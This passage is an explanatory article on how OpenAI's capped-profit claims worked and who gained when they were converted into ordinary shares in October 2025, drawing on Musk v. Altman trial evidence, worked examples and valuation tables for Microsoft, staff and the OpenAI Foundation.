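# Who gained when OpenAI's profit caps were lifted

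## What investors, staff and the nonprofit were owed before October 2025

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. The laboratory first relied on donations, but these could not pay for the computing power its research came to need. In March 2019 it therefore created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) said in its announcement that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise such sums and still serve the mission.

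OpenAI devised its own structure, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit. Anything the business earned beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the company. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI exchanged everybody's claims, including the nonprofit's, for ordinary shares in a new corporation, OpenAI Group. Returns on ordinary shares have no limit. How much anyone gained from the change depends on what they held before, and press reports have often muddled what that was.

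Many of the figures come from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk, who left the nonprofit's board in 2018, accuses OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the charitable mission. Microsoft, which put about $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, is also a defendant.

### What a capped claim was

A share is a percentage of whatever a company turns out to be worth. Someone with 1 percent of a $100 billion company has $1 billion, and if the company grows tenfold (and issues no new shares) that person has $10 billion. A capped claim behaved in the same way only up to a point. It gave the holder a right to part of the for-profit arm's profits until the payments added up to an agreed sum, the cap. Then it ended. If X is what the holder would have collected without a cap, and C is the cap, the holder got

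min(X, C)

and the excess of X over C, if there was any, went to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave an example when OpenAI announced the scheme: at a cap of 100 times the investment, somebody who puts in $10 million loses nothing to the cap until that money has returned $1 billion.

OpenAI's investors had capped returns and, as Sherwood News pointed out, owned no equity in OpenAI. They put money into a subsidiary in exchange for a right to share in any profits it made. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* describes the staff version of this claim as a hybrid of a stock and a bond, and the comparison also fits the investors' version. The claim had a maximum payout, like a bond, but it had no payment deadline and could end up worth nothing, like a stock.

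OpenAI said in 2019 that all its investors and employees agreed to put the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter (its published statement of principles) before their financial stake. It said their paperwork began with a large purple box disclosing this.

Employees held capped claims called profit participation units (PPUs), which OpenAI offered where most technology companies offer stock options or restricted stock. These claims ran through a separate company, Aestas, LLC. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) warns on its first page that Aestas may never make a profit, has no obligation to make one, and may put all its cash flow into research without owing its members anything. By default, a quarter of a grant vested (became the employee's to keep) after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. Nobody could transfer units without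 the company's consent.

The terms were stricter still for people who left. OpenAI could require former staff to withdraw from Aestas. They lost their unvested units and had no right to a buyout of their vested ones, so they could only wait for profits. If they did not sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days, they lost their vested units too, a condition that ordinary shareholders do not normally face when they quit a job.

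### The order of payment

Several groups held capped claims on the same profits, so the order in which they would be paid mattered as well as the size of their caps. *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, by the analyst firm Sacra, gives the fullest public description of that order. The sequence below combines it with OpenAI's own documents and the court record.

1. OpenAI had to make a profit and choose to pay it out. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts. Microsoft also had a say: GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, found an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 that gave investors approval rights over distributions, and Microsoft had put in 85 percent of the investors' money, enough for an effective veto.
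2. The earliest investors and the staff collected first.
3. Microsoft came after them, though it stood to take most of the profits in the near term.
4. Each holder went on collecting until the payments reached its "target redemption amount". This is the term in OpenAI's investment documents for the sum at which a claim counts as paid in full.
5. When OpenAI had paid every capped claim in full, the nonprofit's residual claim began to pay. From then on the nonprofit took everything.

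Steps 2 and 3 are the least certain, because they rest on Sacra's reconstruction and not on a contract. If staff had to receive their full $150 billion target before Microsoft received anything, Microsoft could hardly have taken most of the near-term profits. "First" must then mean that staff were first in line for some early portion of the money, and that the groups shared later profits in proportions Sacra's description does not specify. The division among the capped holders makes no difference to the nonprofit, which came after all of them.

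The nonprofit appears to have been owed returns only after investors and employees had received theirs. This matters because a small share from the first dollar would change the later comparison with its shares. OpenAI's 2019 announcement gives the nonprofit the returns "beyond" what investors and employees could earn, and mentions no other payment to it. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a web page that compiles findings from the court filings, supports the same reading. Citing the judge's order of January 2026, it reports that the nonprofit kept an uncapped residual interest and that the profit cap on the for-profit arm stood "north of $250 billion". Ithildin infers that investors would effectively take all returns up to that total and the nonprofit only what came afterwards.

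A weaker clue comes from a tax filing in which OpenAI's nonprofit declared that it had no "controlled entities" in the tax code's sense. Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit program at UCLA's law school, took this to mean that the nonprofit probably had a right to no more than 50 percent of future profits, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. The 50 percent is a maximum, though people have read it as an estimate of the nonprofit's share. The share could have been zero, since a residual claim pays nothing until everyone ahead of it has been paid. Once they had been, the nonprofit would have received all remaining profits, which is more than 50 percent, so the filing presumably described the position at the time.

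On this evidence, the nonprofit was to receive nothing until the caps were reached. That is the natural reading of OpenAI's own words and of the order as Ithildin summarises it, though none of it strictly rules out the nonprofit receiving a few percent alongside the investors.

With the caps totaling $250 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing if the for-profit arm had paid out $200 billion over its whole life. It would have received $50 billion of a $300 billion payout, and $750 billion, or three quarters, of a $1 trillion payout. An ordinary block of shares would have received the same fraction in each case. The nonprofit's claim was a bet on enormous success, and how good a bet it was depends on how likely one thinks that success was.

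### How high the caps were

The cap of 100 times an investor's money applied only to the first round of investors, in 2019, although Transformer and Astral Codex Ten both describe it as if it applied to everyone. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor separately, and wrote at the time that it expected the multiple to fall in later rounds. The 100-times cap never applied to Microsoft. OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft was not part of the initial round, and that later investors would have different caps.

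Microsoft's terms became public through the lawsuit. According to Ithildin's account of the filings, the first investment, $1 billion in July 2019, had a target redemption amount of $20 billion, a multiple of 20. The March 2021 investment of up to $2 billion had a target of $12 billion, and the January 2023 investment of $10 billion had a target of $60 billion, both multiples of 6. An older forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, records that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", which is consistent with Microsoft's multiple that year.

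The three targets add up to $92 billion on $13 billion, about 7 times the investment. The $92 billion figure made headlines during the trial, but news outlets described it differently. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) treated it as a goal from Microsoft's planning documents. GeekWire's report of the testimony described it as a projection from a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent to the board in January 2023. California Insider used the contract term, "target redemption amount", but explained it as an expected return.

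The contract term is accurate, but the gloss on it is misleading. Smith's memo may well have been used for planning, but its $92 billion figure is the sum of three contractual ceilings. It was the most Microsoft could get under those terms (before any annual increase), not an estimate of what Microsoft was likely to get. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made much the same point in his testimony. When Musk's lawyer asked him about the $92 billion, he replied that the lawyer should also write down "zero" or "negative".

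For the staff, Ithildin lists a target redemption amount of $150 billion, assigned to Aestas in January 2023. This is a ceiling for the whole pool. The cap on any one employee's units can't be worked out from it, and presumably depended on when OpenAI granted them. Outsiders also cited a figure of ten times the value at grant, but it is much less well supported, and the table omits it.

The public knows least about what the most recent investors were owed. The Information reported that the old structure would have kept newer backers such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank from major gains, but it did not give their cap multiples. According to Transformer, OpenAI would have had to repay the investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024, with 9 percent interest, if it did not change its structure within two years.

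| Holder | Money put in | Most the claim could pay | Multiple | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round investors, 2019 | Not given | 100 times each investment | 100 | Contractual cap | OpenAI |
| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | Target redemption amount | Ithildin |
| Microsoft, March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | Target redemption amount | Ithildin |
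| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, before annual increases | 6 | Target redemption amount | Ithildin |
| Microsoft, 2019 to 2023 in total | $13 billion | $92 billion, before annual increases | About 7 | Sum of target redemption amounts, repeated in a planning memo | Ithildin, GeekWire |
| Microsoft, late 2024 | $750 million | Not known | Not known | None | Ithildin |
| Staff, through Aestas | Mostly work, not cash | $150 billion for the whole pool | Not applicable | Target redemption amount | Ithildin |
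| Investors of October 2024 | $6.6 billion | Not known | Not known | None | Transformer |

Microsoft's and the staff's claims total $242 billion. If Microsoft's first $1 billion was 85 percent of what investors had contributed in 2019, the others had put in about $176 million, and a cap of 100 times that adds about $18 billion. The sum is roughly $260 billion, which is consistent with the judge's figure of more than $250 billion. Ithildin lists the judge's figure under 2019, but it matches the claims that existed in 2023 much better. The financial columnist Matt Levine calculated about $272 billion, a figure Zvi repeats in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The difference is small enough that later investors' caps could account for it. So the nonprofit ranked behind roughly $250 to $270 billion of other people's claims, if the caps stayed where they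 were.

### The annual increase

*Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that The Information and The Economist both reported in 2023 that the profit cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, and that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. The trial has since confirmed the increase, at least for Microsoft. GeekWire reported from the courtroom that it was in a footnote in Smith's memo, and California Insider added that the target would also rise with inflation until OpenAI had paid it.

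How much of Microsoft's claim the increase covered is less clear. Ithildin attaches it to the $60 billion target from 2023, while both reports from the trial apply it to the full $92 billion. Taking the full amount, ignoring inflation and assuming that OpenAI paid nothing in the meantime, the cap after *n* increases is

$92 billion × 1.2ⁿ

After ten years this comes to about $570 billion, and after twenty to about $3.5 trillion, or 271 times what Microsoft had invested. If only the $60 billion grew, the totals would be about $404 billion and $2.3 trillion. On either reading, the cap would do little to limit returns over that period.

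The claim began to look like a debt at 20 percent interest. If the increase applied to the unpaid part of the $92 billion, which is one plausible way to write such a clause, OpenAI would have had to pay Microsoft more than $18 billion a year just to stop the balance from growing. In any year OpenAI paid less, the amount owed ahead of the nonprofit, which was last in line, would have grown. The nonprofit would therefore have been much worse off if OpenAI had earned the same total profit slowly rather than quickly.

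The trial evidence doesn't show whether the staff's $150 billion or the first-round caps rose in the same way. They may have, since the 2023 press reports described the increase as a general rule. The increases had little time to compound before the conversion. If the first took effect in January 2025, as Ithildin's dating suggests, Microsoft's ceiling by that October was between $104 billion and $110 billion, plus inflation.

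### Amy Hood's email

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted from the beginning that the caps did much. On 14 July 2019, the month Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI, she wrote to Nadella and other executives about OpenAI's new structure. She wrote that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire, which found the email among the exhibits, does not give the figure she had in mind. The $20 billion target on Microsoft's own investment is the obvious candidate, but she called it Altman's cap, so she may have meant the total for all investors. She also thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling cloud computing than from any capped return.

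Hood had a point about ordinary outcomes. Very few investments return 20 times the money, let alone 100, so a cap that high makes no difference to most investors. But OpenAI had never claimed that the cap would matter in ordinary outcomes. It wrote in its 2019 announcement that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. In a rare, enormous success like that, the cap would send most of the money to the nonprofit. Even if the cap was too high, the nonprofit's claim to the money above it could still have been worth a lot.

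By 2024 enormous profits looked less remote, and investors had begun to bargain over the structure. The condition attached to the $6.6 billion round suggests that they minded the caps, but the evidence is ambiguous because the same restructuring was also expected to loosen the nonprofit's control of the company. Michael Labriola, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, told Transformer that removing that control would by itself make OpenAI considerably more valuable to investors. A Microsoft executive testified that the company's approval rights also covered the restructuring. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that the restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns when it went through in 2025.

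## How the conversion turned capped claims into shares

In the exchange of 28 October 2025, OpenAI divided the shares of OpenAI Group among its investors, its staff and the nonprofit, which it renamed the OpenAI Foundation. Quartz put the company's value at $500 billion at the time. The percentages in the table come from OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the last column shows their worth at that value.

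| Holder | Gave up | Received | Worth at $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | The residual claim on everything above the caps | 26% of the shares, plus a warrant for more | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | Claims capped at $92 billion, before annual increases | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former staff, and all other investors | PPUs and other capped claims | 47% | $235 billion |

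The 47 percent is the least informative number here because OpenAI published one figure for holders who had paid very different prices for very different caps. It covers the staff, early backers such as Khosla Ventures, and newer ones such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank, whom The Information lists among the investors due to receive shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital.

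The exchange abolished the order of payment along with the caps. OpenAI says that all holders now own the same type of stock and share proportionally in any increase in value. The Foundation gave up most of its claim on very large payouts, but it is better protected if the company does only moderately well. If OpenAI Group turned out to be worth only $50 billion, the Foundation's 26 percent would be worth $13 billion. Under the old order, it would probably have received nothing from a total payout of that size.

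The nonprofit may also get money sooner. It no longer has to wait until others have been paid, and can sell some of its shares once there are buyers. In *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced the deal, OpenAI's board chair Bret Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Before the terms were final, OpenAI had said only that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, which is a fifth of a $500 billion company.

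Some holders exchanged more than claims on profit, so their percentages of the shares don't show everything they gained or gave up. Microsoft's new agreement extended its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 and committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. The October 2024 investors' right to repayment presumably lapsed.

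### A formula for the gain

The gain from lifting the cap is the difference between what a holder has now and what the same holder would have had under the old terms, with the company worth the same amount in both cases:

gain = *s* × *V* − *W*(*V*)

Here *s* is the holder's share of the company after the conversion, *V* is the value of the company, and *W*(*V*) is what the old capped claim would have been worth at that value. The shares and the old claim must be valued at the same *V*, because comparing Microsoft's shares in 2025 with its capped claim in 2023 would count two years of ChatGPT's growth as a gain from the conversion.

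Suppose an AI company called Harbor has a capped-profit structure. An investor put in $1 billion and is entitled to 10 percent of whatever Harbor pays out, up to a cap of $10 billion. The investor reaches that cap when Harbor's total payouts reach $100 billion. Harbor then converts, and the investor receives 10 percent of the ordinary shares. For now, assume everyone knows exactly how much Harbor will pay out and that it will do so soon, so its value equals its total payout.

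| Harbor's value | New shares (10%) | Old capped claim | Gain from lifting the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |
| $200 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion |

At $20 billion, the old claim is well below its cap, so removing the cap changes nothing. Above $100 billion, the old claim stays at $10 billion while the shares keep rising in value, so the gain from converting has no upper limit.

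Harbor's investor got a very good deal, because it kept its full 10 percent and gave up nothing for the removal of the cap. OpenAI's investors and staff did give something up, because the Foundation's 26 percent came from them in any outcome too poor to reach the caps. Suppose Harbor's investor had accepted 8 percent of the shares in exchange for its 10 percent of capped profits. At a value of $20 billion, it would be $400 million worse off than before. It would break even at $125 billion, and at $1 trillion it would be $70 billion ahead. The formula already covers this case, since *s* is the percentage the holder actually received. It measures the effect of the whole exchange, including the new percentage and the end of the payment order, though the removal of the cap accounts for nearly all of the gain at high values.

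Something similar happened to Microsoft. The Decoder reports that Microsoft had a claim on roughly 49 percent of OpenAI's profits before the conversion and held about 27 percent of the shares afterwards. Dilution accounts for part of that fall.

At any given value of the company, the gains and losses of all holders add up to zero, because the old claims, including the nonprofit's, together made up the whole company, and so do the new shares. Any gain to investors and staff as a group is therefore an equal loss to the Foundation, and vice versa. The Foundation gains at low values, so it didn't necessarily lose overall.

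One reasonable objection to holding *V* fixed is that the conversion may have raised OpenAI's value. OpenAI says the new structure lets it raise capital and attract and keep staff. If that is right, an unconverted OpenAI would have been worth less, though nobody knows how much less, and everyone, including the Foundation, gained more from the conversion than the formula shows. The formula only shows how the conversion divided a company of a given value, so a claim that it also raised that value needs separate evidence.

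### Growth and new money

Suppose Harbor was worth $20 billion when the investor last checked and had grown to $200 billion by the time it converted. The investor's stake rose from $2 billion to $20 billion, a gain of $18 billion. Lifting the cap accounts for $10 billion of that. The other $8 billion would have come anyway, because the capped claim would have risen from $2 billion to its limit of $10 billion.

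After the conversion, growth is harder to separate from the gain from lifting the cap. If Harbor grows by another $100 billion, the investor's shares rise by $10 billion. That rise is growth, but it is also gain from lifting the cap, because the investor would have received none of it under the old terms. Once a company's value has passed the point where a cap binds, all further growth in the holder's shares counts as gain from the conversion. The holder's gain can therefore be modest in one year and very large in the next without any change in the terms.

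On the day after the conversion, Microsoft told its shareholders that "we have roughly 10Xed our investment". Its new shares were worth $135 billion, a little over ten times the $13 billion it had invested. But that multiple reflects everything that happened since 2019, most of which had nothing to do with the caps.

New money complicates matters differently. Harbor is now worth $300 billion, so the investor's 10 percent is worth $30 billion. Harbor then sells $100 billion of new shares at that price. Including the cash, it is worth $400 billion, and the investor owns 7.5 percent, which is still worth $30 billion. The investor's percentage has fallen by a quarter and Harbor's headline value has risen by a third, but each existing share is worth the same as before.

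OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's holding at roughly 27 percent on an "as-converted diluted basis", which counts everything that could turn into a share as if it already had. It said the figure would have been 32.5 percent without the recent funding rounds. If new shares explain the whole drop, the buyers in those rounds held about 17 percent of the company at closing. Microsoft's percentage fell because others had put money in, so the drop doesn't show whether Microsoft gained from the lifting of the caps.

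Microsoft also recorded $5.9 billion of net gains on its OpenAI investment in its accounts for the nine months to March 2026, mainly a "dilution gain" from the recapitalization, according to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). In the notes to those accounts, Microsoft cites deferred tax on that gain as one reason its tax rate rose. om.co attributes the gain to OpenAI's valuation rising faster than Microsoft's percentage stake fell, and says Microsoft "booked the markup".

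Microsoft's $5.9 billion gain was a dilution gain, an ordinary result of the equity method of accounting. Under this method, an investor records its share of the other company's profits, losses and net assets, and ignores what the shares would sell for. When OpenAI issues shares to others for more than their book value, Microsoft's smaller percentage of the enlarged company can correspond to more net assets than it had before, and Microsoft records the difference as a gain. The $5.9 billion doesn't measure the growth in the market value of Microsoft's stake or the gain from lifting the cap. Marking the stake up to its market value of $135 billion would have produced a gain many times larger.

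### Why subtracting the cap from the share price goes wrong

In the Harbor example, we could find a holder's gain by subtracting the old cap from the value of the new shares, because everyone knew how much Harbor would pay out. That doesn't work for OpenAI, because nobody knows how much it will pay out. A real company's value is what buyers will pay today for uncertain future payouts. It is roughly the average of the possible payouts, weighted by likelihood and discounted for the wait.

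A cap limits what the holder gets in each of those outcomes, so one has to apply it to each outcome before taking the average. The order makes a large difference. Suppose Harbor is worth $100 billion today, so 10 percent of the shares is worth $10 billion, exactly the amount of the cap. Three different futures would justify that price, ignoring the wait and any extra return buyers demand for risk.

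| What lies ahead for Harbor | 10% of the shares, today | Capped claim, today | Gain from lifting the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion for certain | $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| An even chance of $200 billion or nothing | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| One chance in ten of $1 trillion, otherwise nothing | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

In the last row, the capped claim pays $10 billion only in the one case in ten where Harbor succeeds, so it is worth $1 billion today. An investor who swaps it for shares worth $10 billion gains $9 billion, although simple subtraction gives zero, as it does in every row. The more a company's value depends on a small chance of a huge success, as OpenAI's always did, the more a cap takes away and the more its removal is worth.

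In symbols, let *X* be the uncertain total payout, *C* the cap, and E[...] the average over all outcomes. The capped claim is worth E[min(*sX*, *C*)]. If the holder's percentage stays the same, the gain from lifting the cap is

E[max(*sX* − *C*, 0)]

In finance, this is a call option, the right to whatever a thing is worth above a set price. An option has value even when the thing is currently worth far less than that price. The earlier table showed no gain for Harbor at $20 billion, but suppose that value includes a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching $1 trillion. If every other outcome stays below the cap, lifting the cap is worth a thousandth of $90 billion, or $90 million, which is a small gain on a $2 billion stake.

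Another reason subtracting the whole cap makes the gain look too small is that share prices are in today's money, while a cap limits payments that may be many years off. If Harbor's investor had to wait ten years for its $10 billion and could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, that $10 billion would be worth about $3.9 billion today.

Waiting has the opposite effect for Microsoft, because its cap was due to rise by 20 percent a year. Had Harbor's cap done the same, it would have reached about $62 billion after ten years, or about $24 billion in today's money when discounted at the same 10 percent. A cap that grows faster than money invested elsewhere is worth more the longer the holder waits, provided that the profits eventually come. Subtraction therefore gives the holder's minimum gain when the cap is fixed, but it may overstate the gain when the cap grows.

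Another difficulty with the $500 billion price is that buyers probably expected the conversion when they paid it. OpenAI had argued publicly for a restructuring since late 2024 and reached a provisional agreement with Microsoft in September 2025. Someone who sold a capped claim shortly before the exchange, at a price that already assumed it, collected part of the gain in advance. The buyer paid for that gain and may have got little of it. How much a person gained therefore depends on when they sold as well as on the terms they held.

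### The split since closing

The October 2025 percentages went out of date in March 2026, when OpenAI closed a $122 billion round at an $852 billion valuation. The backers included Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). The $122 billion was the total investors had committed, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), so some of the cash may have come later.

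If the $852 billion includes the new money, as such figures usually do, OpenAI was worth $730 billion without it. Its headline value had risen by 70 percent in five months, but the value of existing shares had risen by only 46 percent, because the rest of the increase was cash from the new buyers. Those buyers would hold about 14 percent of the company, and the Foundation's stake would shrink from 26 percent to about 22 percent, worth $190 billion.

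Microsoft's filing for the end of March shows no such shrinkage, and still gave its holding as approximately 27 percent, om.co reports. Microsoft could have kept its percentage by buying 27 percent of the new shares, but that would have cost about $33 billion, and the same filing put its total funding commitment at $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.8 billion. More likely, OpenAI had not yet issued most of the new shares by the date of the accounts, or Microsoft left them out when calculating its percentage. The filing is a poor guide to what Microsoft would hold once OpenAI had issued all the shares it sold in March.

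A table of OpenAI's owners that circulated in April 2026 is a reconstruction of uncertain origin, not OpenAI's own register of shareholders. Some of its figures may well be right, but where it disagrees with a listed company's filing, the filing is more trustworthy because the company is legally answerable for what it tells its shareholders.

OpenAI's plan to list its shares on the stock market may bring better information, because the public version of its filing would have to list the stakes of directors, top executives and anyone who owns more than 5 percent. On 8 June 2026 the company announced that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A confidential filing lets the regulator comment on a draft before the public sees it. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026)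 quotes the company as saying that it had not decided on timing and "it may be a while". A listing had become easier in May, when the jury in *Musk v. Altman* found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case.

Weeks later, The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026), citing the Financial Times, described early talks about giving the United States government a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the March valuation. Other leading AI companies would contribute similar stakes to a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. There was no agreement, and any deal would probably need congressional approval.

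When OpenAI sells new shares at a fair price, existing holders own a smaller percentage of a company with more cash, so their shares keep their value. If it issued the government a 5 percent stake for free, no cash would come in, and every other holder's shares would lose a twentieth of their value. At the March valuation, the Foundation's 22 percent stake would lose about $9.5 billion.

The newest price comes from a funding round that OpenAI had not finished by early December. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. On 6 November it closed a first portion of $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, with SoftBank and the Emirati investment firm MGX taking part, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites a later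 CNBC report that the total had reached $15 billion.

Counting both the March and autumn rounds, and assuming OpenAI issued no other shares, the company would now divide as follows. Each row shows a block of shares, not an owner's total holding. Microsoft and SoftBank, for example, have both bought shares in rounds since the conversion, so each owns more than its original block.

| Block of shares | October 2025, at $500 billion | March 2026, at $852 billion | November 2026, at $1.25 trillion |
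|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 26%, $130 billion | 22.3%, $190 billion | 22.0%, $275 billion |
| Microsoft, from the conversion | 27%, $135 billion | 23.1%, $197 billion | 22.9%, $286 billion |
| Staff and other investors, from the conversion | 47%, $235 billion | 40.3%, $343 billion | 39.8%, $497 billion |
| Sold in March 2026 | None | 14.3%, $122 billion | 14.1%, $177 billion |
| Sold in autumn 2026 | None | None | 1.2%, $15 billion |

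The percentages are estimates, and the real figures for the older blocks are probably a little lower, because OpenAI also pays its staff in shares. The dollar figures in the last column are less certain. They value the whole company at the price paid for about 1 percent of it, and OpenAI had trouble selling even that much. The Financial Times reported on 1 December that the company had extended the round because demand was weak. One adviser to wealthy individuals said that none of his clients had shown any interest, which he had never seen before when an AI laboratory was raising money, according to a Chinese summary of the report, 金融界's *万亿美元估值遭质疑！OpenAI选择推迟上市，并缩减融资规模* (2026).

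A stock market listing will test the price more broadly, though later than many holders hoped. In June, investors expected a listing as early as September. OpenAI now plans it for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

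## Microsoft's stake

Microsoft is the only large holder for which both parts of the gain formula are public: the caps on its old claims and the percentage of the shares it received for them. Its gain is still hard to estimate because Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their cloud and licensing contracts in the same deal, and because a claim whose cap rises every year is difficult to value.

### What Microsoft paid and what it could collect

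Microsoft received a capped claim for its first $1 billion investment, in July 2019. OpenAI also gave it exclusive cloud computing rights, a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and an option to invest another $1 billion, according to GeekWire. Nadella went ahead although Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wanted the company to develop AI itself. In February 2021, during talks over the next investment, Altman wrote that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". That deal, for up to $2 billion, closed the following month, but the public did not learn of it until January 2023. The $10 billion investment came that month, about eight weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, though the companies had been negotiating since the previous summer.

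These details come from exhibits that Musk's side chose to support his case, so they probably show Altman at his most accommodating. The sums are not in dispute.

The most Microsoft could collect on these investments was $92 billion, before annual increases. This was about a third of all the capped claims. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the trial as an expert for Musk that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay every holder's target redemption amount (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

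In Schizer's breakdown, the nonprofit held a small capped claim as well as the residual claim. It received the capped claim in return for intellectual property that the agreement valued at $60.8 million. The target was $6.08 billion, exactly 100 times that value and the same multiple that first-round investors had. The nonprofit was therefore due a little over 2 percent of the first $275 billion, and everything after that.

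### The $341 billion threshold

Microsoft's old claims could have paid at most $92 billion, excluding annual increases in the cap. Its 27 percent stake is worth more than that when OpenAI Group is worth more than about $341 billion. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the stake was worth $135 billion, $43 billion more than the old maximum.

The same figures roughly separate the effect of lifting the cap from the effect of growth. Microsoft's stake, at $135 billion, was worth $122 billion more than the $13 billion it had committed. The old terms would have allowed up to $79 billion of that profit, and the other $43 billion became possible only when the cap was removed.

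At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, Microsoft's original shares were worth about $197 billion, or $105 billion above the old ceiling. Multiplying the valuation by 27 percent gives about $230 billion, or $138 billion above the ceiling, but that ignores dilution.

| Date and company value | Microsoft's shares from the conversion | Excess over $92 billion | Excess over the ceiling after annual increases |
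|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, $500 billion | $135 billion | $43 billion | $25 to $31 billion |
| March 2026, $852 billion | $197 billion | $105 billion | $65 to $79 billion |
| November 2026, $1.25 trillion | $286 billion | $194 billion | $154 to $168 billion |

The third column is based on the assumptions that $92 billion was a true cap and that it did not change. The contracts support the first assumption. The terms of Microsoft's extra $750 million from late 2024 are unknown, but it would raise the total only slightly, by $4.5 billion if OpenAI used the same multiple of 6 as in 2023.

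The 20 percent annual increase makes the second assumption wrong. The last column includes one increase by October 2025 and two by 2026. Its ranges cover both readings of how much of the claim the increase applied to. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so even they are a little high.

All the differences also depend on the share price being right. The November price would have to fall by more than half before the value of Microsoft's shares dropped to the increased level of its old ceiling. The size of the excess is more sensitive to error, changing by $23 billion for every $100 billion change in the company's value. GeekWire reports that Altman called the $500 billion figure a "willing buyer-willing seller market price" in his deposition. That is fair for the shares that changed hands, but anyone trying to sell a quarter of the company at once would probably get less.

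Even with the right ceiling and price, subtracting the ceiling from the value of Microsoft's stake gives only a rough estimate of its gain. Suppose investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion because they saw a 50% chance that it would soon pay out $1 trillion and a 50% chance that it would pay nothing. With a $92 billion ceiling, Microsoft's old claims would have been worth $46 billion, and it would have gained $89 billion from lifting the cap.

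Now suppose success means a payout of $2.2 trillion, but not until early 2034. Discounted at 10 percent a year, an even chance of that was also worth about $500 billion in October 2025. Microsoft's 27 percent of the payout would be $594 billion. The cap would have gone through ten increases by 2034. If they applied to the full $92 billion, the cap would be about $570 billion, and lifting it would have earned Microsoft just $24 billion, eight years later and only if OpenAI succeeded. If they applied only to the $60 billion target, the gain would be $190 billion.

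So the $43 billion could be too low or too high, depending mainly on how soon OpenAI makes its money.

There are also outcomes in which Microsoft loses. On Schizer's figures, it would have collected its full $92 billion by the time OpenAI had paid out $275 billion, whatever the order of payment. Its 27 percent of that sum is $74 billion. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the new terms, since newer investors would have taken part of the money under the old ones too.)

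### How the two sides arrived at 32.5 percent

OpenAI could not convert without Microsoft's consent. Microsoft had no board seat and, as its corporate development executive Michael Wetter testified, "zero voting rights". But it could veto all "Major Decisions", including mergers, payouts and changes to OpenAI's structure, according to GeekWire.

OpenAI was also short of time. A large financing led by SoftBank depended on the conversion closing by the end of 2025, so Microsoft could have put that money at risk just by negotiating slowly.

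This was a strong position, but using it fully would also have hurt Microsoft by starving a company that was spending billions of dollars a year on Microsoft's cloud services and in which Microsoft held a third of the capped claims. OpenAI could also threaten Microsoft. Capital Brief reports that relations were so bad at one point in 2025 that OpenAI considered going to antitrust regulators.

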